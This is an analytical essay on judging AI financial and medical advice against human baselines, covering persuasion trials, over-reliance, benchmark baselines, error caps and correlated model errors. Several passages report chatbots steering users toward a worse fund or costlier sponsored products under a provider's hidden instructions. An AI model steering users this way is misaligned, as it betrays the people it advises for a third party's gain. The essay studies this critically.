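Disclosure didn't protect investors either. Those who used the "bank's" chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. They followed the chatbot about as much as investors who had heard nothing about a bonus. But they weren't told which fund would earn the bonus, and a more specific warning might work better. In a shopping study by Salvi and colleagues, cited by Greubel and colleagues, telling people that a chatbot was promoting sponsored products also didn't significantly reduce its influence.

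The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than lay advisers. The evidence that they beat professionals is weaker, because only 200 investors saw a professional and the difference was not significant when the adviser promoted the worse fund. The professionals' occupations were also self-reported. To find out why the chatbots were more persuasive, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate the conversations. It rated the AI's arguments as more persuasive, and these ratings accounted for much of the difference. But the same model had written the AI's side of the conversations, and it may rate its own style more highly.

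How often the chatbot must be right to help also depends on the user. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice. The neutral chatbot raised this to 95.0% when it promoted the better fund and cut it to 48.4% when it promoted the worse one, so it would need to be right about 84% of the time to help them. Only 28.1% of people who invested less chose correctly without advice, and a chatbot that was right 21% of the time would have helped them. A chatbot can therefore improve decisions on average while worsening those of people who already choose well. Many people in both groups may have chosen the fund with the lower percentage fee, which was the right choice only for the larger sums.

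### Can users tell good advice from bad?

Doctors follow good advice and reject bad advice only some of the time. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without an LLM. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the LLM. When a doctor's own answer was wrong and the LLM's was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and the LLM was wrong, the doctor resisted the bad advice 64.6% of the time.

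Citations increased the doctors' reliance on good and bad advice alike. The doctors judged whether each source the LLM cited supported its answer.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong answer | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted wrong advice after a correct answer | 92% | 35% |

A supporting citation therefore helped most doctors who had been wrong but misled most who had been right. The doctors still gained overall because the LLM corrected more mistakes than it introduced. A less accurate LLM with equally convincing citations could have made their decisions worse overall.

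Doctors who use a strong AI model often don't perform as well as the model does alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In two later trials, AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI still didn't reliably beat the AI alone. Judging a chatbot by its own score can therefore overstate how well its users will perform.

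### When the conversation goes wrong

Members of the public can benefit even less from a model's knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

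| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using LLMs were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing what to do. For this task, an internet search was harder to beat than you would expect from the models' own scores.

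Information was lost when users described their symptoms and again when they chose a final answer. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, often because users hadn't given them enough information to do as well as they did alone. Of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, though in seven of these the user later added more symptoms. Many users then left the relevant condition out of their final answer even though the LLM had mentioned it. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, only about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

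The LLMs also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were acting out symptoms they didn't have, and real patients might describe their own more fully. The models are also long outdated. But more medical knowledge in newer models won't necessarily fix the problem, since models' performance on exam-style questions and in conversations with simulated patients didn't predict how well people would do. Most studies of AI financial advice also give the model a prepared description of the client, so their results may be closer to the first row of the table than to the second.

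A better-designed conversation may help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot given few instructions with two versions of an AI agent that guided people through preparing for a medical appointment. The researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each person's health, and users more often felt prepared. But users answered the survey right after the conversation, so the study couldn't measure whether their appointments went better.

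### Does following personal advice make people feel better?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, run mainly by the UK government's AI Security Institute, that measured whether people acted on a chatbot's personal advice and how they felt later. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or about their hobbies.

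Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of them said they had followed those. More than 60% of participants said they had followed the advice even when the stakes were high. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers or counted a small change as following the advice. Luettgau and colleagues found no sign of algorithm aversion, but the trial had no human advisers, so it can't show whether people would have followed a person's advice less.

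The advice had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. This may be because people who were ready to make changes were more likely both to act and to feel better.

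Everyone in the British trial talked to a chatbot, so both conversations may have helped a little. The trial also tested a single 20-minute conversation with one older model, and a filter replaced any reply that seemed harmful. Sustained use of a specialised tool may work better. Angelucci reports a randomised trial in Mexico of an AI-powered mental health app, which people used heavily for about a month. The benefits lasted even after they used the app less, because they kept up the practices it had taught them.

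## Which people should AI advice be compared with?

Researchers have compared AI advice with advice from private bankers, newspaper columnists and superforecasters, and have sometimes compared people who received it with people on a waiting list. The right baseline depends on what someone is deciding. A saver choosing between a chatbot and a particular adviser needs to know how good that adviser is, while a government deciding whether to encourage chatbots needs to know what people would do without them.

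| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The average adult | Does the AI know more than most people? | Few people would ask a random adult about a pension |
| The average licensed adviser | Does the AI do the job as well as the profession does now? | The average hides wide differences, and the whole profession may do the job badly |
| The best expert | Has AI matched the highest human skill? | Almost nobody can consult this expert |
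| The adviser this person would otherwise use | Should this person switch? | The answer differs from person to person |
| No adviser | Is the AI better than leaving people to manage alone? | It can be a very low bar |
| A professional who also uses AI | Is it still worth paying for the professional? | The answer changes whenever the AI improves |

### The baselines in current AI tests

Existing tests compare AI with very different groups of people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out a Google DeepMind plan for comparing AI systems with people across ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They would recruit a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, give them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and report what percentage the AI outperformed. They require secondary schooling because many real situations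 call for knowledge that people gain through formal education. Their sample would therefore be somewhat better educated than the average adult, but still far less qualified than a licensed adviser.

At the other extreme, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems design and interpret machine-learning experiments. It paid 24 experts to each spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the subject. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 beat that baseline, typically needing less than half as much computing time to reach the same result.

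If three randomly chosen experts attempt a task, the best of them will on average be better than about 75% of experts, so the best of a few attempts isn't the best that any human could do. Counting only the best human attempt still favoured the humans, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged each AI model's results over six attempts.

Some human baselines are assumed rather than measured. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI with general doctors who couldn't look anything up and with science experts, but for office tasks and household chores it uses a human score of 100%, on the grounds that people routinely do them. People also make mistakes in these tasks, so this baseline is higher than actual human performance.

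### Common faults in human baselines

In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluations and found widespread problems. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, list the main ones: samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different test questions for people and AI, and no estimate of uncertainty. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite the same review in pointing out that developers may also claim a model is "above human average" without making clear which humans they mean.

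Sample size matters when comparing a chatbot with financial advisers. Suppose ten advisers score 60% on average on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The 95% interval for the average adviser then runs from about 49% to 71%, so a chatbot that scores 66% could be better or worse than the average adviser. With 190 advisers, the number in the King's College London experiment, the interval would be about 58% to 62%, and the chatbot would clearly be ahead.

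Readers often can't tell whether people and AI worked under similar conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests for AI models that interpret images. Forty-nine gave a human baseline, but only one stated how long the people had to answer. Time and access to information matter at least as much for advice.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers who compare an AI with people report who the people were, how they recruited them and got them to perform well, and how the human test differed from the AI's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The proposal covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but a claim that a chatbot matches financial advisers needs the same details.

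### Placing AI on the whole human range

Romero and colleagues suggest replacing the single baseline with a scale based on everyone in the world. A task's level is −log₁₀(*p*), where *p* is the share of people who would succeed at it. A task is at level 1 if one person in ten would succeed, and at level 2 if one in a hundred would. A developer could then say that an AI system reliably does what only one person in a hundred can do, instead of calling it "better than humans".

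Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked LLMs to estimate how well the world's population would do. They gave the LLMs questions from school and reasoning tests, the share of test-takers who had answered correctly, and a description of them. To check the method, they gave LLMs the results for one group, such as women or younger people, and asked them to predict the results for everyone who took the test.

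On a set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the group's own result. The method did much worse on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, where the average error was 12 to 16 points. The LLMs' predictions there had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, while the groups' unadjusted results had one of about 0.83. The LLMs' adjustment therefore seems to have made the estimates worse on the more varied test, and the world's population is even more varied.

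The scale also works poorly for some of the skills that matter in personal advice. Each level up should cut the share of people who succeed by a factor of ten. But for questions that mainly required understanding other people, the ones rated harder came out as easier, probably because the data included too few of them.

A worldwide scale wouldn't be much use for judging pension advice, but the same idea could be useful within a profession, where it would show differences between clients' situations that an average score hides. Suppose a chatbot gives better advice than 60% of licensed advisers. A client who gets an adviser at random then has a 60% chance of receiving worse advice than the chatbot's, while a client whose adviser is in the top 40% should stay with that adviser.

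### The best human available

Most people can't choose from a whole profession when they need advice. In *The Best Available Human Standard*, an essay published in One Useful Thing when GPT-4 was the leading model, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick therefore proposes asking whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would do better than the best human who is actually able to help. "For many people," he writes, "the Best Available Human is nobody." An experienced co-founder, for example, is more useful to a new business than a chatbot, but such people are hard to find.

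This argument is strong when the question is whether someone benefits, since a person on a waiting list for therapy gains from any chatbot that is better than waiting. But Mollick didn't claim that AI generally meets this standard. He offered "only hints and intuitions" that it might in entrepreneurship and coaching. He also wrote that the AI of the time couldn't yet handle education, health care or mental health well or safely, although many people can't reach an expert in these areas.

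"Available" can also mean either the people someone could ask or the people she would ask. Suppose the woman who has quarrelled with her sister has a wise aunt but would never think of asking her. If the woman is deciding whom to consult, she should compare the chatbot with her aunt. If a company wants to know whether its chatbot helps people like her, it should compare using the chatbot with what they would otherwise have done, which may be to ask nobody.

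The AI in the comparison should be as realistic as the human. Mollick assumed that a child in Uganda could use the same AI as an investment bank, because GPT-4 was free in most countries. That is less true now, because the strongest models often cost money. Free models also did worse than paid ones in Saturn's test of financial questions. A fair test for someone who won't pay for AI would use a free model.

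The best alternative to AI advice may not be a person. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, it was mostly an internet search. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) accounts for this in its scoring guide. To get the highest rating, a team must show that its AI system improves on other alternatives as well as on the status quo.

### Advisers who use AI

An available human adviser may also use AI. In a survey of 800 British adults, 34% said they would consult a human adviser who used AI tools, 40% would consult only a human, and 6% would choose an AI platform alone, according to MoneyAge's *Majority of consumers prefer human financial advice compared to AI*. The survey came from Unbiased, a company that connects people with advisers and so benefits from demand for them.

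As more advisers adopt AI, a baseline of advisers working without it goes out of date, like ForecastBench's superforecaster scores from 2024. An up-to-date experiment would give the same clients' cases to an AI system, to advisers working alone and to advisers using that system. Comparing the AI alone with the advisers who use it would show what clients gain by paying an adviser. That gain can be small among doctors, since doctors using AI didn't reliably beat the AI alone.

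### The advice gap

The advice gap is the difference between the number of people who could benefit from financial advice and the number who get it from a professional. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA on AI in consumer finance, says that only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice. So for most people, the average adviser isn't the realistic alternative to a chatbot.

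The 9% comes from the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), which found that 8.6% of adults had received regulated advice about investments, pensions or retirement in the previous year. This includes the 1.5% who used automated advice, so 7% to 8% dealt with a human adviser. Some of the other 91% got help too, since 17% of all adults had used a government-backed guidance service, such as Citizens Advice or MoneyHelper.

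Suppose, for illustration, that poor financial decisions cost people 2 units a year if they have an adviser, 6 if they have none and 3 if they use AI. The AI is worse than an adviser, but if everyone switches to it, the 91% without an adviser each gain 3 units a year and the 9% with one each lose 1. The average gain is 0.91 × 3 − 0.09 × 1 = 2.64 units a year.

The result changes with who switches.

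| Who uses the AI | Average gain per adult |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.64 |
| Everyone without an adviser, but nobody with one | 2.73 |
| 16% of people without an adviser, but nobody with one | 0.44 |
| 16% of people without an adviser, and everyone with one | 0.35 |
| Only people with an adviser | −0.09 |

The 16% is Mills's figure for the share of people managing their own finances who already use AI to help. With these invented costs, even if every client left their adviser, the AI would help on average as long as more than about 3.3% of everyone else used it. But the clients who left would be worse off unless their advisers were unusually bad.

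Surveys suggest that few people are leaving advisers for AI. Mills reports that people who use AI for their finances tend to be younger, and only 2% of adults under 25 had received regulated advice, compared with 13% to 16% of those aged 55 or over. Many users also treat AI as an extra source. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* asked people who had used AI while shopping for financial products what they did next. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% compared the AI's advice with other information, 13% to 21% spoke to a person at a financial organisation, and 14% to 25% followed the AI's suggestion.

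The example depends much more on the assumption that everyone without an adviser loses 6. Some of these people may lose only 2 on their own, as people with advisers do, and they would lose 1 more by switching to AI. If everyone uses AI, the average gain disappears when fewer than about 27% of people without an adviser lose 6.

Nobody knows what share of people need financial advice but don't get it. The FCA estimates that 29% of adults had no regulated advice but may have needed support, because they had at least £10,000 to invest or would soon draw on a pension pot of that size. Of these, 60% said they didn't need an adviser, 16% mentioned problems such as not knowing how to find one, and 14% mentioned fees. Some of the 60% may be wrong, since people don't always notice their own mistakes. The FCA's definition also leaves out people with debts and no savings, who may need help most.

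### Does this baseline give poorer people a lower standard?

In the invented example, the chatbot meets the standard only for someone without an adviser. Only 4% of adults with a household income below £15,000 had received regulated advice, compared with 13% of those with a household income of £50,000 or more. Judging AI against the best available human would therefore mean approving a chatbot for many poorer people but rejecting the same chatbot for richer ones.

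The reply is that rejecting the chatbot doesn't give anyone an adviser, so a person without one loses 6 a year instead of 3. Comparing the AI with this baseline shows whether people gain from it, but doesn't settle whether the gain is enough or what quality of advice they deserve.

This reply works only if people have no one else to ask. In the FCA's research, 45% of people who had sought debt advice used AI to help, although that group was only about 100 of the 5,026 people surveyed. Mills heard from debt advisers who had to guide clients back to a safer course after a general chatbot gave them incorrect information. Because those clients could reach a human adviser, the chatbot's advice should have to be as good as the adviser's.

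Governments and charities also decide how many free advisers to fund. If a chatbot is judged good enough because it is better than no adviser, that could become a reason to fund fewer. More people would then have no human adviser, as in the weak baseline.

Poorer people may not get the benefit either. Mills found that people who saw no use for AI in managing their money, or who could not be persuaded to try it, were generally older and had lower incomes. With the costs in the invented example, if everyone used the AI, the average gain would be 2.84 in the lowest income group and 2.48 in the highest, because fewer poorer people have an adviser to lose. But if only 10% of the poorer group and 30% of the richer group used it, the average gains would be 0.28 and 0.74.

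Mills recommends that the FCA consider bringing organisations together to develop a free, public-interest AI service with clear routes to debt advice and pensions guidance. This service would improve the help available to people without an adviser, so it answers the objection better than accepting whatever chatbot they can get. Its natural baseline would be the free guidance that 17% of adults already use.

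## Is it enough for AI advice to be better than human advice?

AI advice may not be good enough even if it beats the right human baseline. Supporters of a relative standard think beating the baseline is enough, because people who refuse a tool that errs less than their advisers are left with worse advice. Supporters of an absolute standard reply that some advice is too dangerous to offer even if the human alternative is worse. Most of their arguments are good reasons to look beyond the average error, but only some justify a fixed limit.

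### The cost of waiting

The best-known version of the relative argument concerns self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled what would happen if regulators allowed these cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers, or only once they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios.

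| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, even though the later cars are much safer when they arrive and the public adopts them faster. The early cars start saving lives 20 years sooner and improve by driving. By 2035, five years before the later cars go on sale, they are about 90% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them.

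The model assumes the public will tolerate the early cars' crashes. People tend to judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, and Kalra warned that one crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry. She therefore thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND also noted that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached either threshold. Kalra's spouse co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, though RAND says this did not influence the study.

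Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, makes a similar argument about medicine. The diagnostic error rate is estimated at 10% to 15%, yet nobody warns people away from doctors for that reason. That is a good reason not to demand perfection from chatbots, but it doesn't show that chatbots make fewer mistakes than doctors.

A relative standard also has a practical argument in its favor. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal paper, points out that most professional work has no agreed measure of performance, so doctors judge doctors and academics judge academics. If AI is required to do at least as well as a human in the same situation, those reviewers can keep using the standards they already know. The paper would even allow a diagnostic AI that is slightly worse than the average specialist if specialists are scarce and the AI greatly shortens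 the wait.

A relative standard can still be demanding. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a baseline that excludes drunk and reckless ones. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that a fair comparison should match the conditions in which the cars will drive and account for who bears the risk, which a national death rate does not do.

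### How advice differs from driving

Early release may improve advice much less than it improves driving. Crashes are easy to count, and the cars in the model improve because driving exposes their mistakes. But a bad pension transfer may go unnoticed for decades, and users' ratings, which come sooner, can reward flattery.

It also matters what AI advice replaces. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that robotaxis may attract passengers from public transport, which is far safer than driving. Robotaxis as safe as human drivers could therefore increase deaths. Similarly, a chatbot that is better than the average adviser could still do harm if it draws people away from a good free guidance service.

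AI advice has some advantages over self-driving cars. A user can check a recommendation before acting on it, while a passenger can't check each steering decision before the car makes it. A chatbot can also decline to answer and refer the user to someone else, but a car in traffic has to act.

Regulators can't keep chatbots off the market until 2040, because people already use them. But regulators can still decide which kinds of advice a company may offer, to whom and with what safeguards, and waiting has a downside in each of those decisions.

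### When the experts barely beat chance

If experts do little better than chance, a chatbot that only has to match them can pass with advice that nobody should follow. The stock-market commentators were right less often than someone who always said "stocks will go higher". A saver who asks which shares will rise next month needs to hear that nobody knows, and perhaps the case for a cheap index fund.

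This objection is a reason to choose a better baseline, but it doesn't require a fixed limit. If the comparison includes a simple rule, the chatbot that only matches the commentators fails. Scoring the chatbot's stated probabilities would also penalise false confidence.

Saying less isn't always safer, however. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 medical cases based on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists, along with 1,000 variants of those cases. Panels of doctors rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, following the AI's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

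More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A regulator who made these systems more cautious could therefore have made them more dangerous. The 37% figure applies to patients whose doctors had already asked for a specialist's help, so doing nothing would probably be less risky for the average person with a question. But "nobody knows" is a terrible answer to a question about symptoms that need urgent treatment, though it is a good answer to one about next month's share prices.

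### Rare but ruinous mistakes

A low average error can hide a few disasters. In the invented example below, the chatbot's errors harm its users less on average than the adviser's do.

| | Chance of losing £1,000 | Chance of losing £50,000 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | 10% | 0% | £100 |
| Chatbot | 2% | 0.1% | £70 |

If a million people use the chatbot, about 1,000 lose £50,000. Someone with total savings of £60,000 could reasonably choose the adviser, because losing almost all of it is more than 50 times as bad as losing £1,000.

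It also matters who suffers the mistakes. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars that halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would reject such cars even though they save lives overall. Similarly, a chatbot could improve pension decisions on average while giving worse advice to people with a serious illness.

The best reply is that human advisers cause large losses too, as some did in the British Steel case, so the 0% in the table is generous to them. A fair test would compare the chatbot's serious errors with those of human advisers, separately for groups such as people who are ill. If the chatbot makes fewer mistakes of every kind for every group, this objection fails.

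The objection still holds when a chatbot makes fewer small mistakes than people do but more ruinous ones. Someone then has to decide how many small losses it must prevent to justify one ruined retirement, which can't be worked out from the human error rate alone. One way to decide is to cap serious errors, so that a developer can't offset disasters with small improvements elsewhere.

### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

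Human advisers usually make different mistakes with different clients, while a popular chatbot could give millions of people the same wrong answer. Suppose a million people need advice. If they go to many different human advisers, each person independently has a 5% chance of getting wrong advice. If they all use a single AI model, there is a 3% chance that everyone gets wrong advice and a 97% chance that no one does.

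| Source of advice | Expected number misled | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent advisers | 50,000 | Almost certainly between 49,000 and 51,000 misled |
| One model | 30,000 | 97% chance of nobody, 3% chance of all 1,000,000 |
| Four models that fail independently, each used by a quarter of the people | 30,000 | 89% chance of nobody, 11% chance of 250,000, 0.5% chance of more |

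If every mistake does the same damage, the single model is better, with 40% fewer expected errors. The advisers become the better choice if each mistake does more than about 1.67 times (50,000 / 30,000) as much damage when everyone makes it at once. That could easily happen, since a compensation scheme that can handle 50,000 claims might collapse under a million, and a million savers who sell the same fund together push down the price for one another.

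Real cases are less extreme. Chatbots give different answers when the same question is worded differently, and human advisers share mistakes with one another. For example, the Canadian advisers studied by Linnainmaa and colleagues largely shared a preference for expensive active funds, so their errors were far from independent.

A shared error may also be easier to correct. If the developer finds the mistake after 100,000 people have acted on it, one update can protect the other 900,000. The expected number misled then falls from 30,000 to 3,000. Retraining thousands of advisers would take much longer. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and a mistake in pension advice may go unnoticed for years.

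Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a sudden failure. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same candidates. If both use the algorithm's ranking, the second firm has to take the next candidate on it, when an independent judgement of the remaining candidates might be more useful. The two firms can therefore hire worse employees on average than if both had used their own judgement, even when the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's judgement and each firm is right to adopt it.

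This result carries over to advice only when people compete for the same thing, such as a job or a house. One worker's decision to keep a pension doesn't stop others from keeping theirs. Even in hiring, the damage may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related model of a hiring market and concluded that shared advice didn't seem to pose a grave risk.

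### Would several chatbots solve the problem?

The four models in the table reduce the risk of a mass error only because they fail independently, which real models often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

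Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

We can use this correlation to estimate how much a second or third opinion adds. If *N* equally accurate forecasters have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three chatbots are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Three people whose errors have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent people. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten AI agents running the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

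These figures probably exaggerate how much the models have in common. Jo (2026) notes in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models may fail together simply because a question is hard. On Spiro's measure, two forecasters who both say 50% every time have perfectly correlated errors, because they miss each outcome by the same amount in the same direction. The models Spiro tested were also old and couldn't search for news.

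Models from different companies are still partly independent of each other. In medical tests by Wu and colleagues, combining them worked better than having one company's models review their own answers. So it is worth asking a second chatbot, but two chatbots that agree provide much less reassurance than two people who reached the same view separately.

### What if the provider profits from steering users?

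A company can instruct even an accurate model to recommend whatever pays the company most. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper also describes an earlier study in which researchers nudged 23 leading models towards sponsored products. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

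Human advisers have conflicts of interest too, so an AI's conflicts aren't automatically a reason to prefer human advice. Users can also protect themselves to some extent. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the most effective short request from a user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users have to know to ask, and a company that profits from steering them has little reason to tell them.

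Steering also makes test results less reliable. A company can change a chatbot's instructions for every user at once, so a good score from last month may not apply today. The experiment with two index funds showed that a model able to give the right answer can still follow an instruction to promote the wrong one. Testers therefore need to examine the product people use, including its hidden instructions and any payments for recommendations.

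Suppose a chatbot's advice would leave a user £500 a year better off than a human adviser's, but the company steers £100 of that to a sponsor. The user still gains £400, so the chatbot passes a purely relative standard. Someone who thinks an adviser owes the client loyalty would say that the company has wrongly taken £100, however bad the human adviser was. Measuring accuracy can't settle which standard is right. A ban on paid steering would be an absolute standard that protects loyalty, and the company could still offer the better advice.

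### Who answers for the advice?

When a human adviser makes a mistake, the client usually knows whom to blame and can ask for an explanation. With a chatbot, responsibility may be split between the company that built the model, the one that adapted it and the one that offers it to the public. Mills warns that accountability becomes harder to trace as models change and firms rely more on outside suppliers. About 26% of British adults trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, but few people realise that formal routes to compensation don't cover advice from these chatbots.

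Defenders of the relative standard can reply that compensation is worth little to most clients of human advisers, and nothing to people who have no adviser. If a chatbot prevents more losses than compensation would repair, its users are better off on average. A user who suffers a loss may still object that other users' gains don't help them.

Even an excellent adviser is sometimes wrong, so better accuracy can't remove this objection, but assigning responsibility for errors can. A company could accept liability for serious errors, keep records of the advice it gave and have a person review complaints. The expected cost may be modest. If one user in 10,000 has a valid £40,000 claim each year, compensation averages £4 per user per year. A company that refuses to pay that much may doubt that its error rate is so low, though it may also fear that the same error will affect many users and bring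 thousands of claims at once.

### Combining the standards

Regulators can combine relative and absolute standards. Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must meet all at once. For self-driving cars, these could include being safer than human drivers, limiting particular risks and limiting harm to vulnerable groups. Regulators could similarly require an advice chatbot to do at least as well as both a simple rule and the adviser available to the user, and to keep serious errors below a cap.

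The invented figures below show how this would work for pension advice with a 1% cap on serious errors.

| Source of advice | Wrong advice | Serious errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 12% | 0.3% | Used as a baseline |
| Available adviser | 17% | 2% | Used as a baseline |
| Chatbot A | 14% | 0.5% | Fails because the rule is better |
| Chatbot B | 8% | 1.5% | Fails because it exceeds the cap |
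| Chatbot C | 8% | 0.5% | Passes |

Chatbot B is the difficult case because it beats the adviser on both measures. Rejecting it reduces serious errors if people follow the simple rule instead, but increases them if people go back to the adviser. A regulator who sets a cap therefore needs to know what people will do when a system exceeds it. One option is to let Chatbot B handle the kinds of cases in which it stays below 1% and require it to refer the rest. An outright ban makes sense only if people have a safer alternative and will use it.

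At the other extreme, an absolute standard that tolerates no risk could keep out a useful technology, as *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) warns about self-driving cars. A cap avoids this by accepting some serious errors.

The cap also doesn't limit shared errors, because a model that is usually right can pass the test and later be wrong for everyone at once. Koopman and Widen describe a concert that overloaded the mobile network and stranded a group of robotaxis in another part of San Francisco. Developers could limit how many people such an error in advice reaches by releasing each update to a small group first. If they start with 1% of a million users and find a mistake before expanding the release, it reaches at most 10,000 people.

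### Who would set the cap?

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority choose the acceptable failure rate and the situations it covers before anyone tests the system. The paper compares this to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will accept in exchange for faster travel. Engineers can estimate the number of accidents, but they can't calculate how many are acceptable. If developers chose the acceptable failure rate themselves, they could set it just above their own product's rate.

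The authority would also have to decide whether AI should match the average person or the best one, and whether it should pass for every group of users. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) raises both questions. For pension advice, the FCA could decide after hearing from people who have lost money through bad advice and people who can't get any, since a strict cap may take away the only help the second group has. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes proposals for public input through panels that represent different interests.

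That paper also describes a danger of relative standards whose baseline keeps moving. Unlike a fixed cap, they can let risk build up unnoticed if each new system may be slightly riskier than those already in use. For example, if regulators let each generation make 5% more serious errors than the last, the tenth could make about 63% more than the original baseline (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

### How could anyone check it?

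Testers first need to define a serious error. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three doctors who rated it agreed. This rule reduces the influence of one unusually strict reviewer, but it may miss dangers that only one specialist recognises. A panel judging pension advice could define a serious error as one that risks a large, lasting loss of income.

Testers need more cases to verify a lower cap. If they find no serious errors in *n* independent, representative cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below a cap *c* when (1 − *c*)ⁿ is 0.05 or less.

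| Cap on serious errors | Cases needed, with no serious errors found |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Existing tests are too small to show that a model meets a strict cap on serious errors. A model that made no serious errors on Saturn's 121 financial questions could still have a serious error rate as high as 2.4%. The medical benchmark has 1,100 tasks, but 1,000 of them are variants of the same 100 cases, so they provide much less evidence than 1,100 separate patients would.

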